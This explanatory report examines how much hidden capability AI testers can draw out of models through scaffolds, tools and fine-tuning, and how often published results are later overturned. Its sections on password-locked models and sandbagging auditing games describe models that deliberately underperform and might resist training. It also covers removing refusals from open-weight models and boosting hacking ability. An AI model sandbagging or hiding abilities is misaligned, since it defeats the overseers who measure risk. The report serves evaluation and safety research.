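The nonprofit METR (2024), which tests AI agents, measured the effect of further training separately from that of scaffolding by giving 195 moderately easy tasks to successive versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold. The raw model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, solved 5%. The June 2023 version solved 30%, a gain of 26 percentage points before rounding. METR gained about as much by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

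METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work. It added tools, rewrote the prompts, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well. But METR didn't have full access to the model and expected that substantial gains remained possible.

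The gain from a developer's own training also varies from task to task, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found by comparing raw models with the best results that others had reached after further training. A tester therefore can't apply one multiplier from the literature to every dangerous capability.

### Changing only the scaffold

In 2024, METR found that two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than its own simplest one with the same model. More recent experiments suggest that a bad scaffold can hide a lot of a model's ability, but that replacing a decent scaffold with a very good one usually adds little.

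METR (2026) compared its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports tests of three open-weight models in three scaffolds each. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three open-source scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, used questions that require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The largest differences come from HAL, a leaderboard for AI agents, whose results appear in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

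| Tasks | Models | Scaffolds compared | Difference with the model fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks for measuring time horizons | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 | Commercial coding products and general-purpose scaffolds | Not statistically significant |
| 642 software engineering tasks | Three open-weight models | One with a single tool, two with several | 5.8 to 7.5 points for one model, smaller for the others |
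| 50 command-line tasks | Qwen 3.6 Plus, MiniMax M2.5 | Three open-source scaffolds | 0 to 8 points |
| 139 general-assistant questions | Five closed models | A simple loop and two scaffolds with separate planning | 3 to 28 points |
| HAL | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, o4-mini | A software engineering scaffold and a generalist one | 34 to 48 points |

On HAL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the scaffold built for software engineering and 34% in the generalist one. A tester who had used only the generalist scaffold would have missed half of what the model could do. By contrast, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples, so neither was clearly better. METR quadrupled the token limit to 32 million in case Claude Code needed more, but the result barely changed.

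In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. The effects are larger than these shares suggest. If half of all runs succeed, a scaffold's average success rate would typically differ from the overall average by about 3 percentage points, and a model's by about 8.

Starace's 28-point difference may overstate how much the scaffold helped. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly in the simple loop and 84% in a scaffold that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. But the simple loop also had different tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The two planning scaffolds had the same tools as each other and helped Opus by nearly the same amount, so the tools may explain much of the gap. The figure also excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting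 those as failures shrinks the gap to 14 points.

Starace predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. On the harder questions, however, the strongest Anthropic model gained at least as much from scaffolding as the weaker ones, while GPT-5.5's score varied by only about 6 points across scaffolds. More structure can also lower scores. When Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, had to write a complete plan first, it scored 22.6% on the easier questions, well below its score with either of the other scaffolds.

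Scaffolds with similar success rates can use very different numbers of tokens. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, one of Vats and Golev's scaffolds solved 48% of the tasks using about 28,000 tokens per solved task, while another solved 50% using about 1.15 million. An attacker who switched from the second to the first would get roughly 40 times as many successes from the same number of tokens, but comparing only success rates would hide this gain. Few of the tasks involved security, and no scaffold solved more than 17% of those that did.

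### Tools made for the job

Specialised tools can matter more than the structure of the scaffold. In *CTIFoundry* (2026), researchers tested GPT-5.4 on nine kinds of defensive work with cyber threat information, giving it purpose-built lookup tools, written guidance for each task, both or neither. Its average score was 0.61 with neither, 0.67 with only the guidance, 0.75 with only the tools and 0.83 with both.

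On one of the nine tasks, the combined effect was stronger than the averages suggest. The guidance alone raised the score from 0.32 to 0.35, and the tools alone raised it to 0.60. Adding the two gains would give about 0.63, but the model got a perfect score with both. On another task, neither made any difference. Testers who try one improvement at a time can therefore miss a large gain, and an attacker who knows a particular kind of target well may be better at finding the right combination.

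General-purpose tools are easier for a model to replace. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which two models attempted hacking tasks without their Python, command-line and text-editing tools. Scores fell only slightly because the models found simple workarounds, such as reaching the same programs by another route. The testers had left those programs installed, and removing them might have lowered scores further.

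### Why fine-tuning is a stronger test than prompting

Fine-tuning is the strongest of the common tests for hidden ability because the tester doesn't have to find a prompt that brings the ability out. The tester needs only some examples of good answers or a way to grade attempts.

To check how well elicitation works, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training capable models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They could measure a model's real ability with the password, then see how much of that ability they could recover without the password.

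On tasks that need long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each example contains much less information. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some locked with a different password. When the researchers had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts. This still recovered most of the ability unless the examples were very poor.

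Fine-tuning worked less well when many of the examples were wrong, no matter how many examples the researchers used. This could seriously limit fine-tuning if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples. Fine-tuning alone also can't show how much a model would gain from better tools or a better scaffold.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that need fewer resources. The researchers too hid skills behind passwords, and they developed a second training method that hid them more robustly. Prompting was enough to recover the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the skill hidden by the second method. A team that had tried every prompt it could think of would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't write the code.

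A model that is sandbagging, or failing deliberately, can look just like one that lacks the ability. Fine-tuning can often remove the underperformance even if evaluators haven't proved that it exists.

A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model was hiding an ability, because the training may have taught it something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes calling this elicitation if training only makes the model more reliable at things it could already do, and creation if training enables it to do new things. Someone investigating sandbagging needs to know which happened, but the distinction matters much less for the elicitation gap, because an attacker who does the same training gets the ability either way.

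### A blind test of sandbagging detection

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which of their models had hidden abilities, but a real tester wouldn't. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test with two teams. The red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged unless they received a password and three that were honest. It also gave two of the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

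The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three honest models of sandbagging, and the only model it said should be deployed was a sandbagger. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine.

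The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on one correct answer raised the first sandbagger's scores so sharply that the team identified it, but the team still judged only two of the five models correctly. It had run out of time to try the method on hacking tasks, the only ones where the second sandbagger underperformed.

After the game, the researchers tried fine-tuning themselves. Fine-tuning on one example raised the second sandbagger's hacking score by about 35 points, although sandbagging had lowered it by only 13. Fine-tuning had recovered the hidden ability and apparently added more. One of the honest models also gained 10 points on a set of science questions, so a large gain is not reliable evidence of sandbagging.

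Taylor and colleagues concluded that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. They recommend that developers fine-tune models on the kind of task the evaluation uses. Neither training on other tasks nor training the model to stop refusing requests recovered any of the second sandbagger's hacking ability. The recommendation is hard to follow in biology, where testers have good reasons not to write worked examples of the most dangerous tasks.

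These results may overstate how easily testers can recover abilities that weren't hidden deliberately. A password-locked model has already learned the whole skill, and training on a single example can often undo the training that hides it. An ability that testers have overlooked in an ordinary model might exist only as separate pieces that the model has never combined, and one example might not be enough to combine them. Testers also couldn't use a password to check whether they had recovered the full ability.

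A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might also resist training, for example by never producing the good answers that reinforcement learning would reward. But it might have to reason about when to underperform, which would give testers a chance to catch it. The sandbaggers in the game didn't need to, because the red team had trained them directly to underperform. Both were based on Llama 3.3 70B, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to other models.

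### Models that anyone can retrain

The developer of a closed model can control who fine-tunes it and monitor what they do, but nobody can supervise the retraining of an open-weight model. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that removing safeguards increased usable dangerous capabilities more in larger models. Testing the released version with its refusals intact can therefore underestimate the capabilities available to attackers.

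OpenAI tried to allow for this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical experts, relevant data and a compute budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers first trained gpt-oss to refuse almost no unsafe requests, without damaging its general abilities. They then used reinforcement learning to improve it separately at biology, giving it access to a web browser, and at hacking, training it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

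The biology training helped considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Of OpenAI's biology tests, it beat o3 on only one, by one point, and on SecureBio's tests the two models scored about the same.

The gain from hacking training on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no version of the model solved any of the five cyber ranges without hints. The team also tried training on successful examples and letting the model choose among several possible actions, but neither added more than four points. It estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set, which is probably more than an attacker could make unnoticed on a live system.

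The difference between the two results makes sense, because fine-tuning helps most when it removes whatever is limiting the model. In biology, refusals had been limiting the model, and browsing gave it useful information. It had never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing rarely helped with them. It mostly failed them because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early, and training on hacking challenges didn't fix those faults.

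The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the High level in either field. That conclusion is reasonable for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's limit. Their training sets were fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were simple. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those.

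The result also may not hold for newer models. Gpt-oss couldn't solve even the easy ranges unaided, but a year later the open-weight Kimi K3 finished AISI's 32-step range in one of ten attempts. A model that makes fewer general mistakes might benefit much more from training in hacking.

### What retraining might restore to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, tried to reduce this danger in its next model, K3.1 Pro. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training before publishing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above Kimi K3's 33%.

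Removing the material doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept 48 of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the two models share a base and differ mainly in their later training, with the newer model receiving far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. General practice at writing code and finishing long jobs probably accounts for much of the 48 points. If so, a developer can't remove most of a model's hacking ability without also making it worse at the work its customers want.

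An attacker who retrained K3.1 Pro on hacking material could plausibly recover the missing 9.5 points. Practice challenges are easy to find, and a computer can check whether an exploit works, so reinforcement learning is practical. The failure to improve gpt-oss in this way is only mildly reassuring, because gpt-oss lacked general competence, whereas K3.1 Pro seems to lack only some specific practice. An attacker could also exceed 90.5% by training for hacking alone, since the version of the model that achieved that score was trained for many purposes.

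Some evidence suggests that restoring filtered training data might not help much. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data in gpt-oss's original training, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. Wallace and colleagues suggest that restoring the data might therefore not help attackers much in the short term, though they acknowledge that they didn't try it. In Moonshot's case, removing the material did lower the score, so there is more lost performance to recover.

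Large models are harder to retrain. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot places K3.1 Pro in the class of models with three trillion parameters, about 25 times as many as the larger version of gpt-oss. Retraining a model that size would take expensive hardware and the expertise to use it, which rules out most amateurs but not a state or a well-funded criminal group.

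The best way to settle the question would be to repeat OpenAI's experiment on K3.1 Pro, with hacking material in the training set and a better scaffold. According to Maier, Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November, and attackers who have them can run the same experiment.

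## Have published AI capability results been overturned by later testing?

Several outside teams have repeated published evaluations with more effort and achieved far higher scores. The two best-known cases, both from 2024, concern hacking. A higher score may reflect a newer model rather than better elicitation, so somebody has to retest the same model on the same tasks to tell which it was.

### Project Naptime, 2024

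*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) reported how well language models could break small programs that Meta had generated for the purpose. In one group of tests, the model had to use a buffer overflow to make a program print a score it couldn't normally produce. In another, it had to crash a program with a more complicated memory bug. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the overflows and 0.16 on the memory bugs. The Meta team concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence.

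Two months later Project Zero, the Google team that had exploited the glibc bug in 2014, published a retest. Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought Meta had made the tasks unrealistically hard. Meta gave the model the program's source code and required it to reply immediately with an input that would break the program. The model couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program, or revise an answer that was nearly right.

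Project Zero's framework, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, Python, a debugger and an automatic check on its answers, with up to 16 steps per attempt. The team had been developing Naptime for its own research since mid-2023, so the retest drew on about a year of work.

| GPT-4 Turbo's score | Buffer overflows | Memory bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's published result | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 (with better crash detection) |
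| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 |

On the overflow tests, most of the improvement came from the tools. Repeating Meta's prompt 20 times earned only partial credit, and Project Zero expected scores from that approach to level off at about 0.5. On the memory bugs, GPT-4 Turbo needed both the tools and the extra attempts to do well. Some of the improvement there came from the grading, because Project Zero added software that detects memory errors more reliably. This change alone doubled the score for a single attempt with Meta's prompt, from 0.16 to 0.32.

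Glazunov and Brand then lowered their own result. Some of the memory tasks had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended, because the program would crash if it read an unexpected character. With that solution removed, GPT-4 Turbo's score over 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55, still well above the 0.32 the model scored with Meta's prompt on the corrected tasks.

Weaker models gained less. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 on the overflow tests with Naptime and 0.19 with Meta's prompt, across 20 attempts each. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, scored 0.26 with Naptime. Its score rose to as much as 0.72 after the team added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability, an instruction that was not in Meta's prompt.

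The retest overturned Meta's scores but not its broader conclusion. Project Zero also thought that models needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers, who have to decide where in a large system to look. The score of 1.00 on the overflow tests was the maximum, so those tests could not measure further improvement.

### The InterCode-CTF retest, 2024

*InterCode* (2023) introduced a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in October 2023. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of the 81 tasks it attempted, or 29%. In December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that they had solved 81 of 85, or 95%. They had spent weeks improving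 a fairly simple agent.

The jump from 29% to 95% overstates what the extra effort achieved, because Palisade used newer OpenAI models. Palisade also left out 15 tasks that its agent couldn't have solved, mostly because they relied on web resources that were no longer available. Palisade's experiments with GPT-4o allow a fairer comparison.

In the original InterCode setup, the model could take ten actions per task, saw only its last five, and received at most 500 characters of output from each. GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. Palisade then let the model see its full history, installed more hacking tools, raised the limit to 30 turns, and had the model write down its reasoning before each action. With these changes, plus a planning step and five attempts, GPT-4o solved 79. It solved two more when a stronger model, o1-preview, wrote the plan.

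No single change explains the result. When Palisade removed one improvement at a time, the agent solved two to eight fewer tasks. The techniques were all well known, so anyone could have done the same in a few weeks.

Memorisation may account for part of the success. The agent used a web address from one task while working on another, which suggests that it had seen the tasks in training. When an agent was asked to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven of those were probably just easy. Turtayev and colleagues think OpenAI's training data included some of the benchmark but that the gains were genuine. GPT-4o had the same training data when it solved only 26 tasks, which supports their view. But better prompting can also bring out memorised answers, so memorisation could still explain some of the gain.

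Testers no longer learn much about the best models from InterCode-CTF, but researchers still use it for weaker ones. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it to test small models that people can run on their own machines. For stronger models, testers have moved to harder benchmarks such as *ExploitGym*, which draws its tasks from real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel.

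### Revised time horizons

METR has revised its own results both up and down. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models for which METR had published them, and compared the old and new figures for seven, of which five rose and two fell. GPT-5's horizon at a 50% success rate rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while an early GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

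These changes came mainly from revisions to the tasks, so they are weak evidence of how hard METR had tried the first time. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was faulty. Six of the seven new estimates fell within the original confidence intervals, which were very wide.

Changing the testing software had a smaller effect, but it did involve elicitation. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in METR's previous software, apparently because its scaffold suited them. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in the previous software and 6.0 minutes in its replacement. A published estimate can therefore fall because the second test elicited less of the model's capability. On the new tasks, results were nearly identical in both.

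In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake. Its method assumes that a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure had included a penalty on large values of β, which made the curves too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

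Even the corrected figures are sensitive to the data behind them. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but it occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR recalculated the horizon as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, the result fell to 9 hours, even though this change could only improve the model's record. The estimate fell because perfect scores on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper. Using only the tasks METR had kept private gave about 7 hours.

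Other reasonable choices push the estimates up. METR estimates how long most of its tasks take by averaging the times of the people who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. It also found that the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation.

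Long projects outside the test suite also suggest that some measured horizons were too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff points to agents that had written a web browser and a compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months. The agents did better than a naive reading of their measured horizons would have predicted. But these projects were unusually well specified, and people are more likely to hear about successes than failures.

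### When the model changes too

One of AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview also appears to have been overturned. In April 2026, the model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT systems that came first. In later tests, the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

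However, AISI had received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in development. Both tests allowed up to 100 million tokens, so the better result probably came mostly from the newer checkpoint. Luck may also have helped. If both checkpoints were equally capable, had ten attempts each, and succeeded three times in total, all three successes would go to the newer one about 10% of the time.

More effort might have helped the first checkpoint too, but AISI didn't report a test with a larger budget, so the two published results can't establish how much of the original failure was due to insufficient elicitation. They do show that an evaluation can go out of date while the model's name stays the same. AISI wrote that later iterations of a model can "meaningfully change our estimates of frontier capabilities."

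OpenAI had left open whether GPT-6 Astra was Critical for hacking, so its later reassessment of the model as Critical did not overturn a negative finding.

AISI has also shortened its estimate of the doubling time for hacking horizons, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months. Better new models can change the trend, so the revision doesn't imply that AISI had underestimated any earlier model.

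### The Frontier Lag audit

Most academic evaluations never get a retest like Palisade's, but Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, checked many of them for warning signs. They searched 112,303 records, mostly from January 2022 to April 2026, and found 18,574 papers that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields including medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. An AI model extracted the details, and the researchers checked its work against a hand-coded sample.

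The audit compared the strongest model in each paper with the best one publicly available when the tests took place, using an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. In 82% of the 12,668 papers the researchers could score, the strongest model tested was below the best available. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

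The median gap of 10.45 points depends heavily on an assumption about when the tests were run. Only 18.4% of the papers with usable full text gave a test date, and for most of the others the audit assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points. Assuming no delay raised the overall median to 14.84 points, while assuming a full year lowered it to 3.83. Academic papers do tend to test weaker models, but 10.45 points may considerably overestimate the gap.

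Some papers used models that were very old by the time the papers appeared. The audit classified the main model in 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025 as GPT-3.5 or earlier, but only 174 of these named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the rest referred only to "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5.

Papers also left out most of the information that a reader would need to judge the elicitation:

| What the paper should state | Share of full texts that stated it |
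|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models that have a reasoning mode | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested.

Gringras and Salahshoor also counted papers that tested a model at least 12 points behind the best, used weak or undisclosed elicitation, and made a general claim about AI without comparing the model with people. In fields where they expected such a comparison, 8.9% of papers had all of these problems. This figure doesn't measure how often researchers elicited models poorly, because a paper could fail on elicitation just by not mentioning whether it had used a model's tools.

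The audit didn't rerun any evaluations, so it doesn't show how many conclusions were wrong. A paper that tested an old model might have reached the same conclusion with a new one. The audit found no significant difference in general ability between the models used in papers with negative conclusions and those used in papers with positive ones. If outdated models were producing many of the claims that AI can't do something, the papers with negative conclusions should have used weaker models. The audit didn't make the same comparison for prompts, tools or token budgets.

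### Can anyone calculate a revision rate?

The published revisions have too many different causes for a simple count to mean much:

| Result | First figure | Later figure | Same model? | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | 0.05 | 1.00 | Yes | Tools and repeated attempts |
| GPT-4 Turbo, memory bugs with Naptime | 0.76 | 0.55 | Yes | Removal of an unintended solution |
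| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 26 of 85 | 79 of 85 | Yes | Better agent and repeated attempts |
| Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | Not completed | 3 of 10 attempts | No | Newer checkpoint |
| GPT-5, time horizon | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | Yes | Different tasks |
| GPT-4 (one version), time horizon | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | Yes | Different tasks |
| Recent models, time horizons | As first published | Up to 20% lower | Yes | Correction of a statistical mistake |

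Only the overflow and InterCode results show that more effort greatly improved an unchanged model's performance. The first GPT-4o figure was Palisade's own baseline, not someone else's published result.

A revision rate also needs a denominator. Suppose that testers have published N low scores, that other teams have retested n of them with more effort on the same model, and that k of those scores rose substantially. If the retests settle the matter for the n results, the share of all N scores that were too low lies between

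k/N and (k + N − n)/N

If ten of 200 low scores were retested and eight rose, 80% of the retested scores were too low, but the share among all 200 could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. The 80% is a poor guide to the other 190 because people don't choose retests at random. For example, Project Zero chose to retest CyberSecEval 2 after noticing that the benchmark's method conflicted with their experience of finding vulnerabilities.

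For AI evaluations, nobody has a reliable figure for N, n or k. METR's January update comes closest because it starts from a known list of 33 models, but METR left out 19. Some had been withdrawn from public use, some would have needed a different scaffold, and others were too weak to affect the trend. Once a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer test whether its old score was too low. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) points out that companies also update models that remain available, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its experiment.

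Other retests take place but stay unpublished, at least for a while. METR publishes a time horizon only when the model is public and METR can stand behind the estimate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR cautions readers against treating its results as a complete record. Companies can withhold evidence too. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. When a company privately retests its own model and gets a higher score, there is no outside evaluator to disclose that the result was withheld.

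Low scores attract more challengers because a single success can refute them. A team that fails to reproduce a high score may have used a worse scaffold, so overturning the score usually requires finding a fault in the test or showing that the model cheated. Upward revisions would therefore be more common even if testers erred equally often in both directions.

People who challenge claims of high capability often dispute what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview. Some noted that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks, which disputes how exceptional Mythos Preview was but accepts the scores. Models can also look too capable because researchers are less likely to publish failed attempts to use them.

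A usable estimate of how often published results are revised would need a list of evaluations, including unpublished ones, with the exact model version, prompts, tools, token budget and number of attempts for each. It would also need records of why the model failed, because the score alone doesn't show this. In one setup in *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 scored zero on 138 of 200 chess evaluations. It had run into an output limit in 97 of those and given a wrong answer in the other 41.

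Someone would then have to choose low scores at random, retest the same model versions with a fixed amount of extra effort, and publish every result. Developers would need to keep old versions available. The study wouldn't have to be large. If 10 of 50 randomly chosen scores rose substantially, the estimated rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 34%. That rate would apply only to the amount of extra effort in the study, much as Microsoft's revision rate covered only the first month after a patch. A team with a larger budget might overturn more scores.

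## Do evaluators have reason to try as hard as attackers?

Project Zero and Palisade got better results partly because they kept working on tasks that earlier testers had stopped working on. Attackers often have a stronger reason than testers to keep going. They can continue as long as another week of work seems worthwhile, while a tester usually stops when the release date arrives, the budget runs out or the answer looks good enough.

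### What one more week is worth

Let c be the cost of another week's work, V the value of a success to whoever is paying, and p the chance that the week brings one. The week is worth paying for if

pV > c

Suppose a tester and an attacker are equally skilled, and each spends $20,000 a week on salaries and computing. All figures in this example are hypothetical. Each has a 20% chance of success in the first week. People try their best ideas first, so the chance falls by a fifth after each failed week, to 16%, then 12.8%, and so on.

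A successful attack would earn the attacker $2 million, so it is worth continuing until the weekly chance of success drops below 1%. That takes 14 weeks and gives a 64% chance of success overall. Finding the same ability is worth $150,000 to the tester's employer, because the company can add safeguards and avoid embarrassment. At that value, a week of testing is worth paying for only if its chance of success is above 13.3%, so the tester stops after two weeks, with a 33% chance of success overall. An attacker who starts where the tester stopped still has a 46% chance of success.

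The tester stops early because most of the harm from an attack would fall on people who aren't paying for the test. If the attack would do $50 million of damage and an early warning would prevent it, 28 weeks of testing would be worthwhile. Most of the benefit would come much sooner, though, since eight weeks would give a 59% chance of success, and going from 14 weeks to 28 would add only about one percentage point.

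Progress in real research is less regular. A team may spend months building tools and then advance quickly, in which case stopping early loses much more than it does here.

Attackers also have other ways to reach their goals, which makes successful elicitation worth less to them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a sophisticated group may find it easier to pursue its goal directly than to spend heavily on eliciting a model that isn't much better than its own experts. If the attacker in the example could earn $1.9 million without the model, the model would add only $100,000, and the first week would barely break even. This reasoning no longer holds if the model exceeds human ability or makes attacks cheap enough to run in large numbers.

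### How long testers get

OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4 in 2023. By April 2025 it was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, according to a Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), from Investing.com, adds that the newspaper spoke to eight people and that the cuts affected both OpenAI's staff and outside groups.

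METR described similar conditions that month. TechCrunch reports in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* that METR had less time with o3 and o4-mini than with the earlier o1, and expected "higher performance" to be possible with more elicitation effort. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

Evaluators of Anthropic's models faced the same problem. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new methods, build a scaffold for the task or rerun failed tests. Those steps turned low scores into high ones in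 the Naptime and InterCode retests. In the hypothetical example, having four weeks instead of one would raise the chance of success from 20% to 47%.

Some arrangements lasted longer and gave outsiders deeper access in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first cases in which outsiders worked inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the agreements OpenAI signed in November with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

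| Testing | Time allowed | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 6 months | Safety testing before release |
| OpenAI models, early 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week | Safety testing before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, 2025 | About a week | Outside tests before release |
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | 3 weeks, one person | Monitoring of AI agents inside the company |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | 6 days | The break-in at Hugging Face |
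| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | 4 months, six people | Whether models covertly work against their developer |

The embedded projects also had time limits. METR and Redwood Research originally planned two days at OpenAI and got two more visits to resolve open questions. Even then, they couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that a fixed deadline can discourage evaluators from following up on an unexpected finding, because that would delay the planned work.

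These projects also differ from most dangerous capability evaluations because they examine whether models misbehave inside the company and whether anybody would notice. An evaluator could do that very well without learning how much a skilled criminal group could get out of the model. Companies have so far expanded access mainly for studying this kind of misbehavior.

### What testers can see and what they can publish

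An outside tester's access depends largely on what the developer chooses to give. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that testers are often limited to black-box access, in which they send the model questions and read the answers, and that their access rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch. Grey-box access adds some view of the model's internal state, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and may include fine-tuning on the tester's own data. White-box access lets the tester examine and change the model's internal workings.

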